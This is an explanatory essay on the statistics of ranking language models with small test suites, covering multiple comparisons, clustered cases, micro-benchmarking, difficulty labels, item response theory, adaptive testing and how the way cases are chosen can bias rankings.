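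Comparing many models produces more false alarms. The 40 combinations of model and prompt in Arawjo's example make 780 pairs. If all 40 were equally good, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 39 of those pairs on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, but then one combination would have to beat another by 15 discordant cases to none, a 50-point lead on a suite of 30. Arawjo recommends less conservative corrections. Even with those, in trials on real benchmark results with 10 to 100 cases and only three or five models, the best model was significantly ahead of all the others only about 15% of the time.

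### Why four variants of a puzzle are not four cases

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent, meaning that once the tester knows how good a model is in general, its result on one case doesn't help predict its result on another. The four variants of one puzzle in the invented suite are not independent, because a model will probably solve all four if it has found the trick and fail all four if it hasn't.

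If *m* related cases all have the same correlation *r* with one another, they carry as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

effective number = *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Four variants whose results have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.6 independent cases. If the correlation is 1, the variants' results always agree, and the four count as one case. A's wins then drop from six to three, and the discordant cases split 3 to 3.

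A *clustered standard error* estimates the effect from the results themselves. For each pair of cases in the same cluster, it multiplies the two cases' deviations from the average. It then sums the products, divides by the square of the number of cases, and adds the result to the variance. In the example, the average difference is 0.1 and each variant has a difference of 1, so each deviates by 0.9. Four variants form 12 ordered pairs, each contributing 0.81, and their total divided by 30² is 0.0108. Adding this to the original variance of 0.0097 raises the standard error of the gap from 9.8 points to 14.3. About 14 independent cases would give the same precision.

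The correction for clustering is unreliable on small suites because it has to estimate the correlation from very few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which groups of questions share a common difficulty, like several questions about one passage of text. On small suites, the ordinary and clustered normal intervals both covered the true value less often than they should have. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters covered it often enough. For a tester with one puzzle in four versions, writing three different puzzles instead is easier than fitting such a model.

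### Cutting large benchmarks down

The calculations so far rest on assumptions about how results behave. Researchers can also measure how well small suites rank models by keeping only a few cases from a large benchmark and checking whether they put the models in the same order as the full benchmark. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, did this with four benchmarks: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions). They used the stored answers of several hundred openly available models from public leaderboards.

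In each trial they split the models at random, normally using 300 to help choose the cases and 50 others to test the small suite. They grouped every pair of test models by the difference in their scores on the large set, in steps of half a point. For each group they counted how often the small suite ranked the pair in the same order as the large set. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest gap at which the two orders agree at least 80% of the time. They averaged the results over 50 trials.

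This is the looser of the two standards above. It requires the suite to put two models in the right order four times in five, where guessing would do so about half the time, but the difference between them doesn't have to be statistically significant.

Besides random choice, they tested several ways of picking cases to represent the rest. *Anchor Points* groups cases on which the probabilities that the 300 models gave to the right answer rise and fall together. It keeps the most central case in each group and weights it by the size of the group. *tinyBenchmarks* first fits a statistical model from item response theory, which estimates each case's difficulty and each language model's ability. It then groups cases with similar estimates and keeps one from each group.

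| Cases kept | Benchmark | Random choice | tinyBenchmarks | Anchor Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | MMLU | 20 points | 12.5 points | 3 points |
| 50 | MMLU-Pro | 6.6 points | 5.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 100 | MMLU-Pro | 4.4 points | 3.7 points | 3.7 points |
| 250 | MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard | 2 points or less | 2 points or less | 2 points or less |

The figures for random choice are close to what theory predicts. A random set of cases orders two models correctly 80% of the time when the gap between them is about 0.84 standard errors. If one model passes and the other fails on 30% of cases, that gap is 6.5 points for 50 cases, 4.6 points for 100 and 2.9 points for 250. The last figure is somewhat more than the measured 2 points, perhaps because models with nearly equal scores disagree on fewer than 30% of cases.

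When a test suite has very few cases, well-chosen ones can clearly beat random ones. On MMLU, ten random cases could separate models only if they were at least 20 points apart, while ten cases chosen by Anchor Points separated models that were closer than that. On BIG-Bench Hard, Anchor Points needed a gap of 6 points, while the other methods needed about 15. But with ten cases from MMLU-Pro, no method could correctly order models two points apart more than 65% of the time.

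The advantage disappears as suites grow. Random choice was competitive from about 250 cases on, and Anchor Points was the worst method at 1,000 cases. At that size, nearly half of its groups contained a single case, while a few very large groups were each represented by only one case.

A test that can detect only gaps of four or five points or more often can't reliably rank similar models. Yauney and colleagues looked separately at 32 models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 cases, every method had a minimum detectable difference of at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other. Even with 1,000 cases, most methods could not reliably order the 21% of pairs that were within 2 points.

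### Why a hand-written suite is likely to do worse

In these experiments, chance is almost the only source of error in a random subset. The researchers know the full set of cases, each case is equally likely to be selected, and the right answer is the ranking on the full set. A tester who writes 30 cases from scratch has no such set to draw from. The cases come from one person's ideas over a few afternoons, so several may test the same idea, and they may over-represent something that one model happens to do well. More cases from the same person would not remove that bias. The minimum detectable differences for random subsets are therefore better read as the smallest differences that a hand-written suite of the same size could detect.

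The tester also cannot easily get the advantage of Anchor Points, which needs a large pool of existing cases and the results of many models on all of them. The method uses the probability that a model gives to the right answer, which gives more information than a pass or fail. Many commercial services do not reveal this probability, and it has no simple equivalent for a long piece of code or an essay.

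The subsets work almost as well on new cases from the same source. When Yauney and colleagues tested them on the held-out half of each benchmark, the minimum detectable difference rose by no more than half a point on the three larger benchmarks. When they built a separate small suite for each MMLU-Pro subject, it rose by an average of 1.2 points for random choice and 0.4 for Anchor Points.

### When tiny suites are enough

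The best argument for small suites is that many comparisons are not close. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, a benchmark that ranks models on 16 groups of tasks with about 65,000 examples. For the 37 models they analyzed, using a tenth of the examples gave nearly the same ranking as using all of them. With 1/400 of the examples, the benchmark still sorted the models into the same small groups.

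The small versions mostly lost distinctions that the full benchmark could not make reliably either. Even with every example, models in neighbouring places often changed order when the researchers resampled the examples. For models two places apart, a quarter of the examples was enough to keep the average error rate below 5%, and for models further apart a hundredth or less could be enough. The choice of tasks mattered more than the number of examples. Perlitz and colleagues found that a different, equally reasonable set of task groups would quite likely have changed the ranking and the winner, so they advise saving money by cutting examples rather than tasks. But a hand-written suite usually takes all its cases from one or two kinds of task.

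Yauney and colleagues explain that the top of a ranking often survives such cuts because the best model is usually far ahead of most of the others. Among their 32 similar models, two thirds of the top model's comparisons showed a gap above the 5-point minimum for 25 cases, compared with one third for a model in the middle. This protects a strong model from finishing near the bottom, but it doesn't help a tester whose two candidates are both near the top.

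In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) found that small test sets gave stable scores. The DERELAB program generates puzzles in defeasible reasoning, in which a model has to draw a conclusion and withdraw it if later information contradicts it. They generated 20 new test sets, each with 30 conversations for each of two kinds of puzzle, and ran eight models on all of them. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences rather than from which test set was used, was 0.949. No model's scores differed significantly from one test set to another.

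Two features of the experiment help explain this stability. First, each conversation asks several questions, about 13 on average for one kind of puzzle and 4 for the other, so 30 conversations give roughly 380 and 130 graded answers. Because answers from the same conversation are related, they provide less information than that many independent cases, but more than 30 would. Second, the models differed widely in accuracy. On the easy version of one kind of puzzle in the main evaluation, Llama-3.1-8B answered 47.8% of the questions correctly and Gemma-4-12B 87.2%. By the formula above, about 20 independent cases would be enough to detect that gap. An intraclass correlation reflects the spread across all the models and both kinds of puzzle, so it can be close to 1 even if two neighbouring models swap ranks between test sets.

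## Difficulty labels and which cases separate models

A's lead in the invented suite comes from the hard cases, and the third premise is that it is reasonable to count hard and easy cases equally. Many people would rather give hard cases extra weight, but that requires knowing which cases are hard and for whom.

### Three meanings of "hard"

Whoever writes a case can give it a *difficulty label* such as easy, medium or hard, often by estimating how many steps the answer takes. Difficulty can also be judged by how long people take on the case or how many of them fail it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, grades tasks by the time a skilled person needs. A case's *empirical difficulty* is how often a stated group of models fails it. The tester has to name the group because a case that every small model fails may be trivial for the leading ones.

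In the invented suite, the cases labelled hard were harder than those labelled medium only for B. A passed 58% of the medium cases and 63% of the hard ones. The labels still look sound when the two models' results are combined, with 95% of attempts passed at easy cases, 63% at medium ones and 31% at hard ones, but the drop from medium to hard comes entirely from B.

### How well authors' labels predict failures

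Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, checked an author's difficulty labels against the results of twelve models on IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, each with the passage needed to answer it. The labels are based on the reasoning each question requires. The 160 easy questions need a single step, the 182 medium ones need several clauses or a calculation, and the 64 hard ones span several documents or need complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models, the first three in this table.

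| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4% | 76.4% | 73.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 82.5% | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.1% |

With only 64 hard questions, any one model's scores could depart from a steady decline by chance. The average across models is better evidence, and it is flat. Chance could still hide a real drop of several points, but is unlikely to hide a large one. Pall suspects that the hard questions are easier than they look because their passages state which rule replaced which, while a medium question often depends on one subtle qualifying phrase.

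The type of question was a much better guide to its difficulty than the label. The models averaged 67% on numerical questions and 84% on questions about what a rule says, and mostly the same types were hard for all of them. They averaged 92% on spotting contradictions between two passages, but that score overstates their ability. The right answer to 53 of those 62 questions is "No", so a program that always answered "No" would score 85%.

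Empirical difficulty also depends on the grader. The figures above come from string matching, which can mark a model wrong for writing "50%" where the answer key has "fifty per cent". Pall regraded the same answers with a small language model, phi4-mini, and the ranking changed almost completely. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from tenth place to first. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its score of 89.7% but fell from first to ninth because most of the other models' scores rose. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.27, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). With only twelve models, that is not clearly different from zero.

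Neither grader is a reliable standard. Pall read 174 answers on which phi4-mini and another model judge disagreed, and sided with phi4-mini only 43% of the time. But the regrading undermines one of the three steady declines, Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which Pall attributes to the string matching.

Authors' labels sometimes work better. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 openly available models on quiz questions that their writers had labelled by difficulty for human players. Average accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 52% on intermediate ones and 48% on expert ones. But on topics where the models scored poorly, they scored about equally poorly at all three levels, while people's accuracy in a small pilot study fell gradually. Only four of the 30 models correctly answered what is on the pin that Katniss receives in *The Hunger Games*, yet all 30 gave the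 correct diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville.

### What people find hard

People's results on a test case are better evidence of its difficulty than the author's guess, though they can also mislead about how hard it is for models. For *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. For example, a football coach, a drink made with egg and a profession all lead to *advocaat*. Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 test puzzles. The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three speakers solved them and gives the share of each group that each model solved.

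| People who solved it | Puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 63.2% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 72.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 41.5% | 68.6% | 82.7% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 55.8% | 78.9% | 93.3% | 95.3% |

Every column rises, so the puzzles that people found harder were also harder for these models, though the pattern is less regular for the weakest models in the study. But GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 72.5% of the puzzles that had defeated all three people. A tester could correctly label those puzzles "hard" relative to the others and still be wrong to expect the model to fail. Three attempts are also only a rough measure of difficulty, since a fourth person would probably have solved some of the 43.

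Programming tasks show a similar link. Before any of the current systems existed, annotators estimated how long each task in SWE-bench Verified would take a person. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares those estimates with the results of the top ten leaderboard entries. Of the 285 tasks that all ten solved, annotators had rated 49% as taking under 15 minutes and none as taking over four hours. Of the 51 that none solved, they had rated 33% as taking over an hour, but 14% as taking under 15 minutes.

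Earlier work on simpler neural networks found much the same. Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, used the answers of about a thousand people to estimate the difficulty of sentence pairs and film-review phrases. With some exceptions, the networks made more errors on the items that people found hard. Two of them got worse at the hardest review phrases as their training data grew.

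Differences between what is hard for people and what is hard for models can depend more on a question's subject matter than on how much reasoning it requires. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that on Japanese quiz questions, models have more trouble than people when the answer has no Wikipedia entry or is a number. Surface features of the text are a poor substitute for results from people or models. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) found that measures such as sentence length and word rarity together explained less than 10% of the variation in what was hard for three small, older models to learn.

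That study did find that the models had more trouble with sentences whose meaning people disagreed about. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies in which models graded pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between disagreement among human graders and poor grading by models. Human disagreement may therefore help predict which cases models find hard on some tasks but not on others.

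### Why the models' own failures are a circular measure

A tester could avoid this guesswork by running the models first and labelling the cases they fail as hard, but the labels would then depend on the results they are supposed to help interpret. Three such rules lead to different conclusions when applied to the invented suite.

| Rule for calling a case hard | Hard cases | A passes | B passes |
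|---|---|---|---|
| B failed it | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| A failed it | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| At least one of them failed it | 15 | 6 | 3 |

If one model's failures define the hard cases, the other model is bound to look better on them. Counting a case as hard if either model failed it treats the models alike, but adds nothing to the totals. A still leads by three cases, and the gap doubles from 10 percentage points to 20 only because the tester has removed 15 cases that both models passed. Luck also affects the labels, because if B failed a case on one unlucky run, the case becomes "hard" and A gets credit for solving it.

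Difficulty labels can explain the result only if they come from models outside the comparison. The choice of those models still matters, because keeping only the cases that a model similar to B fails could put B at a disadvantage.

### Cases on which all models agree

Cases on which A and B agree don't affect the gap between them. In a larger field, a case cannot affect the order if every model passes it or every model fails it. If *k* of *N* models pass a case, the number of pairs of models that the case separates is:

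pairs separated = *k* × (*N* − *k*)

Twelve models form 66 pairs. A case that six models pass separates 36 of them, a case that eleven pass separates 11, and a case that all twelve pass separates none. Pall found that 148 of IndiaFinBench's 406 questions separated no models, because all twelve passed 143 of them and all twelve failed the other five. The 134 questions that four to nine models passed, a third of the total, accounted for 69% of the separations.

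The Dutch puzzles waste less of their length. Counting each setting of a model separately, only four of the 200 puzzles defeated all 27 entries, and only four were solved by all of them. (An entry got credit for a puzzle if it found the answer with the clues in any of their six possible orders.)

Removing the cases on which all models agree makes a lead look larger without making it more certain. The invented suite has 21 such cases, and without them A scores 6 out of 9 and B scores 3 out of 9. The gap grows from 10 points to 33, but the p-value is still 0.51 because the exact paired test already used only those nine cases. Liu and colleagues tried this on the top thirty SWE-bench Verified entries by keeping only the 209 tasks on which the top twenty differed. The spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the test separated no more neighbouring entries than before.

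A tester may still have reason to keep such cases, because an easy case can show that a new version of a model has lost an ability, and a case that every model fails today may separate next year's models.

### Item response theory

Psychologists developed *item response theory* for human exams. It is a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability together with the properties of each case. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model passes a case is:

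*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the model's ability. The case's *difficulty*, *b*, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The case's *discrimination*, *a*, is how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. The steeper the rise, the better the case separates stronger models from weaker ones. Ability has no natural unit, so researchers often set a group's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a three-parameter version, which adds a minimum chance of passing because a weak model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

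The *information* from one case measures how much its result narrows down a model's ability:

information = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

If a case has a discrimination of 1 and a model's ability equals the case's difficulty, the model passes half the time, and the information is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A model three units above the difficulty passes 95% of the time, and the information is 1 × 0.953 × 0.047 = 0.045. A tester would need five or six such cases to learn as much about the stronger model as from one case matched to its ability.

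| Ability minus difficulty | Information if *a* = 1 | Information if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A sharply discriminating case is very informative about models whose ability is near its difficulty and almost useless for models far from it. The information from independent cases adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Thirty cases with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability give a total of 7.5 and a standard error of 0.37. If the model's ability is three units above the difficulty of every case, the standard error is 0.86, which is nearly as large as the typical spread between models.

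In real results on the Dutch puzzles, too, whether hard or easy puzzles separated two models better depended on how strong the models were. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Luna by 9.3 points on the puzzles that no person solved but by only 2.0 points on those that all three people solved. The gap between two much weaker models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 4B, was instead larger on the puzzles that everyone solved, at 32.1 points compared with 16.3 on those that no person solved.

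### Whether hard cases should count for more

The two-parameter formula has a surprising consequence for the third premise. The ability that best fits a model's results is the one that satisfies this equation, where each sum runs over all the cases and a result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

sum of (*a* × result) = sum of (*a* × *P*)

The right-hand side rises with ability, so if two models take the same cases, the one with the larger left-hand side gets the higher estimate. The left-hand side is the total discrimination of the cases a model passed, so difficulty has no effect on their order. Passing a hard case is good evidence of high ability, but failing an easy one is equally good evidence of low ability. If the two cases have equal discrimination, a model that passes only the hard one gets the same estimate as if it had passed only the easy one.

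If all the cases separate models equally well, weighting them equally gives the right order. If some cases separate models better than others, those cases should count for more, whether they are easy or hard. A tester who gives hard cases extra weight needs some other reason, such as that their real work consists of hard problems.

A stays ahead of B under most choices of weights. It passes five more hard cases than B but one fewer easy case and one fewer medium case, so it leads as long as five hard cases are worth more than an easy and a medium case together. If easy, medium and hard cases are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, A wins by 38 to 26. If they are worth 3, 2 and 1, the models tie at 46. A firm with mostly simple work might prefer the second scale, or one that favors easy cases even more, because failing a simple job would do it more harm.

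The third premise is therefore a defensible default, and equal counting is not what put A ahead. But the equation assumes that cases are independent, and no weighting by difficulty can correct for the fact that four of the five hard cases that only A passed are variants of one puzzle.

### Why a few models cannot supply the parameters

Two models produce too few results to weight the 30 cases by their discrimination. They give 60 results, but the formula has 62 unknowns, two for each case and one for each model.

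*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) describes two ways estimates fail when there are few models. A case's estimated difficulty tends to infinity if nearly every model fails it, and to minus infinity if nearly every model passes it. Its estimated discrimination becomes infinite if every model above some ability passes and every model below it fails. With only A and B, every case is affected. The 21 cases on which they agree have no finite difficulty. If A is the more able model, the six cases that only A passes have no finite discrimination, and the three that only B passes would need a negative discrimination, which the formula does not allow.

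More models help, but many are needed. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) had 15 models and thousands of cases, but the two-parameter fit still didn't settle on sensible values. The traditional advice for human exams is to have at least 200 test-takers. A one-parameter version, which assumes that all cases discriminate equally, worked and gave exactly the same ranking as the plain scores. This agreement doesn't further support the ranking, because when all models take the same cases, the one-parameter version always ranks them by the number they pass.

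Successful fits use far more data than a small suite provides. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) fitted parameters for 820 problems using more than a million answers, graded with partial credit, from 53 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Even so, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tens or hundreds of models can give much less precise parameter estimates than the large samples of people who take exams. Adding cases doesn't solve this, because the precision of a case's parameters depends mainly on how many models attempt it.

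For multiple-choice questions, *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) gets useful parameters from as few as five models by using which wrong answer each model chose, not just whether it was wrong. Cases that ask for code or free text have no fixed list of wrong answers to use this way.

Weaker models do beat stronger ones on some real cases. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models by their overall score on a benchmark, ran each 20 times on every question, and flagged questions on which weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance should allow. They repeated this with three different sets of six models. Depending on the set of models, they flagged 48% to 58% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, but only 4% to 8% of the competition problems in MATH, which is close to the 5% that the method can flag by mistake. When they read some of the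 flagged questions, they found faulty wording and grading, but a flag doesn't prove that a question is faulty. On one benchmark of school arithmetic problems, the flagged share rose from 4% to 28% when they switched to models from several developers.

### Ranking a wide field and ranking its leaders

Whether a suite can separate models depends on which models the tester wants to compare. Liu and colleagues examined all 134 SWE-bench Verified entries with a recorded result for each of the 500 tasks. They measured reliability with a coefficient called *KR-20*, after the twentieth formula in a paper by Kuder and Richardson:

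KR-20 = *n* ÷ (*n* − 1) × (1 − sum of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ variance of the totals)

Here *n* is the number of cases and *p* is the share of entries that pass a given case. If success on one case were unrelated to success on another, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), and KR-20 would be zero. If the same entries pass many of the cases, the totals spread out and KR-20 approaches 1. By convention, researchers want a KR-20 of about 0.7 for studies of groups and 0.9 for decisions about individuals.

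| Entries compared | All pass | All fail | Tasks that separate any of them | KR-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 134 | – | – | 468 | 0.994 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 | 0.940 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 | 0.722 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 | 0.475 |

Across all 134 entries, the variance of the totals was about 125 times what unrelated tasks would produce. Across the top ten, it was less than twice what unrelated tasks would produce. Both calculations used the same tasks and grader, but the top ten entries are so alike that the differences between their totals depend heavily on which tasks happened to be included.

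The exact paired test gave a similar result. Among the top thirty entries, it could not separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. Neighbours' total scores typically differed by one task, although their results differed on about 61 tasks, some in favour of each. The test separated 194 of all 435 pairs in the top thirty, all of them further apart in the ranking, but only 41 after a correction for the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest publishing three broad tiers instead of thirty ranks, but the corrected test gives only two. They had one run of each entry, so these figures leave out the variation between runs and, if anything, make the ranking look more certain than it is.

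On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks, the same method separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. The entries' scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, so both the larger number of tasks and the wider spread of ability helped.

A task's discrimination also depends on the models used to estimate it. Liu and colleagues fitted the two-parameter formula to all 134 entries and found that average discrimination was higher for tasks on which the top ten all agreed (2.52) than for tasks on which they differed (1.82). The tasks on which they agreed separate a 2023 system from a 2025 one very well but cannot distinguish between 2025 systems. Overall, the benchmark gave 2.3 times as much information about a mid-ranked entry as about one near the top.

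Suppose a tester runs a 30-case suite on ten models, from a tiny one that fits on a phone to the best available, and the resulting order matches what everyone already believes. That is good evidence that the suite can separate strong models from weak ones, but almost no evidence that it ranked the top two correctly.

Liu and colleagues estimate that a typical pair of neighbouring entries at the top of the ranking, excluding exact ties, would need 52 times as many tasks of the same kind, or about 26,000, before the gap between them became significant. The leaders solve largely the same tasks, so most new ones would not separate them. If two entries differed on about 11% of the tasks and one of them won 60% of those, about 900 tasks would be enough.

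### Choosing cases to suit each model

A case is most informative about models whose ability is near its difficulty, so a tester can save effort by giving different models different cases. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) does this with Fluid Benchmarking, a method adapted from a technique used in computerized exams. The method first uses earlier models' results to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question in a large benchmark. A new model then answers one question, and a program estimates the model's ability from the result. The program picks the unused question that is most informative at that ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats these steps until it has used a set number of questions.

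The method was tested on six models, each saved at many points during training, using six benchmarks. The scores were checked by using a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. The table shows the average error in rank positions, so lower is better.

| Questions used | Random questions, pass rate | Random questions, estimated ability | Adaptive questions, estimated ability |
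|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Ten adaptive questions predicted ranks nearly as well as 500 random ones scored by pass rate. Most of that gain came from estimating ability instead of counting passes. Adaptive choice mainly made the scores steadier. With 50 adaptive questions, scores fluctuated from one saved version of a model to the next about a third as much as pass rates on random questions did. Adaptive choice also avoided most questions with wrong answer keys, because these tend to separate models poorly. In MMLU, mislabelled questions averaged 0.75 per hundred random questions and 0.01 per hundred adaptive ones.

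These gains come from models in training, whose ability ranges from near-random guessing to fully trained. They do not show that ten questions can separate two leading models of nearly equal ability. Choosing questions adaptively also loses some of the benefit of a paired comparison, because two models may answer different questions. The comparison then depends on the fitted difficulties being accurate.

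The method also needs a large pool of questions and recent results from many earlier models on all of them. This study used results from 102 models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no earlier model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so a new model that outperforms all its predecessors soon reaches questions that the method cannot rank by difficulty. They recommend refitting the parameters regularly.

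Someone who has just written 30 cases has neither the pool nor the results that the method needs. They can borrow only its aim, by writing more cases that models of about this strength sometimes pass and sometimes fail. To avoid circularity, they should identify those cases by trying drafts on comparable models that are not in the ranking.

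## How the way cases are chosen can favour one model

The fourth premise, that the choice of cases favoured no model, can be false even if the tester is honest. Someone who wants useful cases may collect the failures of the model they use every day, write about topics they know well, remove cases that their favourite model already passes, or, after seeing the scores, drop cases that look broken. These habits are reasonable, but each can lower one model's score more than another's.

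### Collecting the everyday model's failures

Suppose the tester uses B for daily work and records 100 of the tasks. B always passes 40 of them, passes another 40 half the time and never passes the other 20, so its true pass rate is 60%. The tester runs B once on each task and keeps the ones it fails.

| B's chance of passing | Candidate cases | Kept after one run | B passes on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
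| 100% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 40 | about 20 | about 10 |
| 0% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 100 | about 40 | about 10 (25%) |

B scores 0% on the kept cases at first because the tester kept only cases that B had failed. On a second run it scores about 25%, since it passes half of the cases it had failed through bad luck. A tester who ran a new version of B at this point could easily mistake the rise for progress. Rerunning does not remove the remaining loss of 35 points, because the tester kept every case that B never passes and none that it always passes.

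Suppose A is equally good, with a pass rate of 60% on the 100 tasks, but its failures are unrelated to B's. For A, the kept cases are effectively a random sample, so it still passes 60% of them. If 10 cases in a suite of 30 come from B's failures and the other 20 favour neither model, A will pass 12 + 6 = 18 on average and B 12 + 2.5 = 14.5. A therefore has an expected lead of 3.5 cases even though the models are equally good. If all the results are independent, A finishes ahead about four times in five and B about one time in seven. If the tester reuses B's original failed runs instead of running B again, A's expected lead grows to six cases.

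In the invented suite, A passed five of the eight hard cases and B passed none. The tester would see almost exactly this result if the hard cases were B's recorded failures and A were no better than B, but also if A were better at hard puzzles. A reader can't tell which explanation is right from the results alone, and so needs to know where the cases came from.

Unrelated failures are an extreme assumption. If the same cases were hard for both A and B, A would also score about 25% on the kept cases, and fresh runs of both models would show no lead. The top entries on SWE-bench Verified are closer to this second situation. The two leaders each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and Liu and colleagues report that together they solved 414, so each solved 18 that the other did not. If a tester had collected the 104 tasks that one of them failed, the other would have scored 17%, compared with 79% if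 their failures had been unrelated. Ten such cases in a suite would give the other model a lead of about 1.7 cases instead of 7.9, even before any rerun.

Anthropic's advice to start a suite from real failures makes sense for a team that wants to know whether it has fixed its product. But the same cases are a poor way to choose between the product's current model and a rival, because they were selected from the current model's failures. This bias against the model the tester knows best may encourage people to switch models more often than they should.

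A collection of failures also tends to contain too many bad questions. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, give the example of asking for "a capital of Georgia", which could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. A question like this may have the same failure rate as a hard but clear one. Their measure of how well a question exposes model weaknesses therefore gives a lower score to questions that skilled people disagree on.

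They also found that questions written to defeat models can quickly stop defeating them. They compared four sets of questions using 9,347 human answers and answers from ten models. TrickMe, the set that best separated people from models in 2020, had lost much of that power by 2024. On two others, Bamboogle and FM2, skilled models had been doing better than skilled people since 2022. An old list of B's failures may therefore be weak evidence about the current version of B.

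### Why a model's vote cannot help its own score

Some benchmark builders use a panel of models to filter their questions. MMLU-Pro dropped questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard, a subset of the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel solved and that meet other criteria. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) proves that under rules of this kind, a model's own vote can never raise its score on the remaining questions.

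A panel of four models might keep a task only if at most one of them solves it. One model's result then affects the decision only when exactly one of the other three solves the task. In that case, the panel keeps the task if the model fails it and removes the task if the model solves it.

To find the size of the penalty, compare the kept tasks with those that would remain if an outside model had the member's seat. Let *k* be the number of tasks kept when the member votes. Let *e* be the number kept only when the member votes, and *l* the number kept only when the outsider votes. Let *s* be the member's score on the tasks kept when the outsider votes. Then:

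score with the outsider voting − score with its own vote = (*e* × *s* + *l* × (1 − *s*)) ÷ *k*

No term on the right-hand side can be negative. Suppose the member's panel keeps 100 tasks, and the member solves 30 of them. If an outsider votes in the member's place, the panel drops six tasks that the member failed and adds four that the member solved. The member then solves 34 of 98 tasks, or 34.7%, so its own vote had lowered its score by 4.7 percentage points.

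Li used stored results to measure the penalty for being on the panel, drawing random panels of different sizes. The penalty is how much more a member's score rose when an outsider replaced that member than when the same outsider replaced another member.

| Models voting | BigCodeBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 to 9 points | 9.8 points |
| 8 | 4.07 points | 6.48 points |
| 64 | 0.5 to 0.6 points | 1.03 points |
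| 96 | 0.39 points | – |

In a larger panel, a single model's result decides less often whether a task stays. Doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty on BigCodeBench, but the penalty fell more slowly on MMLU. A tester who keeps only the cases that B fails is using a panel of one, so B's result decides every case.

The proof applies only when the same answers are used for voting and scoring. With fresh answers, the effect could in principle go either way, so Li tested that case too. BigCodeBench presents each task in two forms, a detailed description inside the code and a shorter instruction in ordinary language. When eight models voted with their answers to the first form, each lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 points on its answers to the second. At other panel sizes, the penalty on the form not used for voting was also about a third of the penalty on the form that was used.

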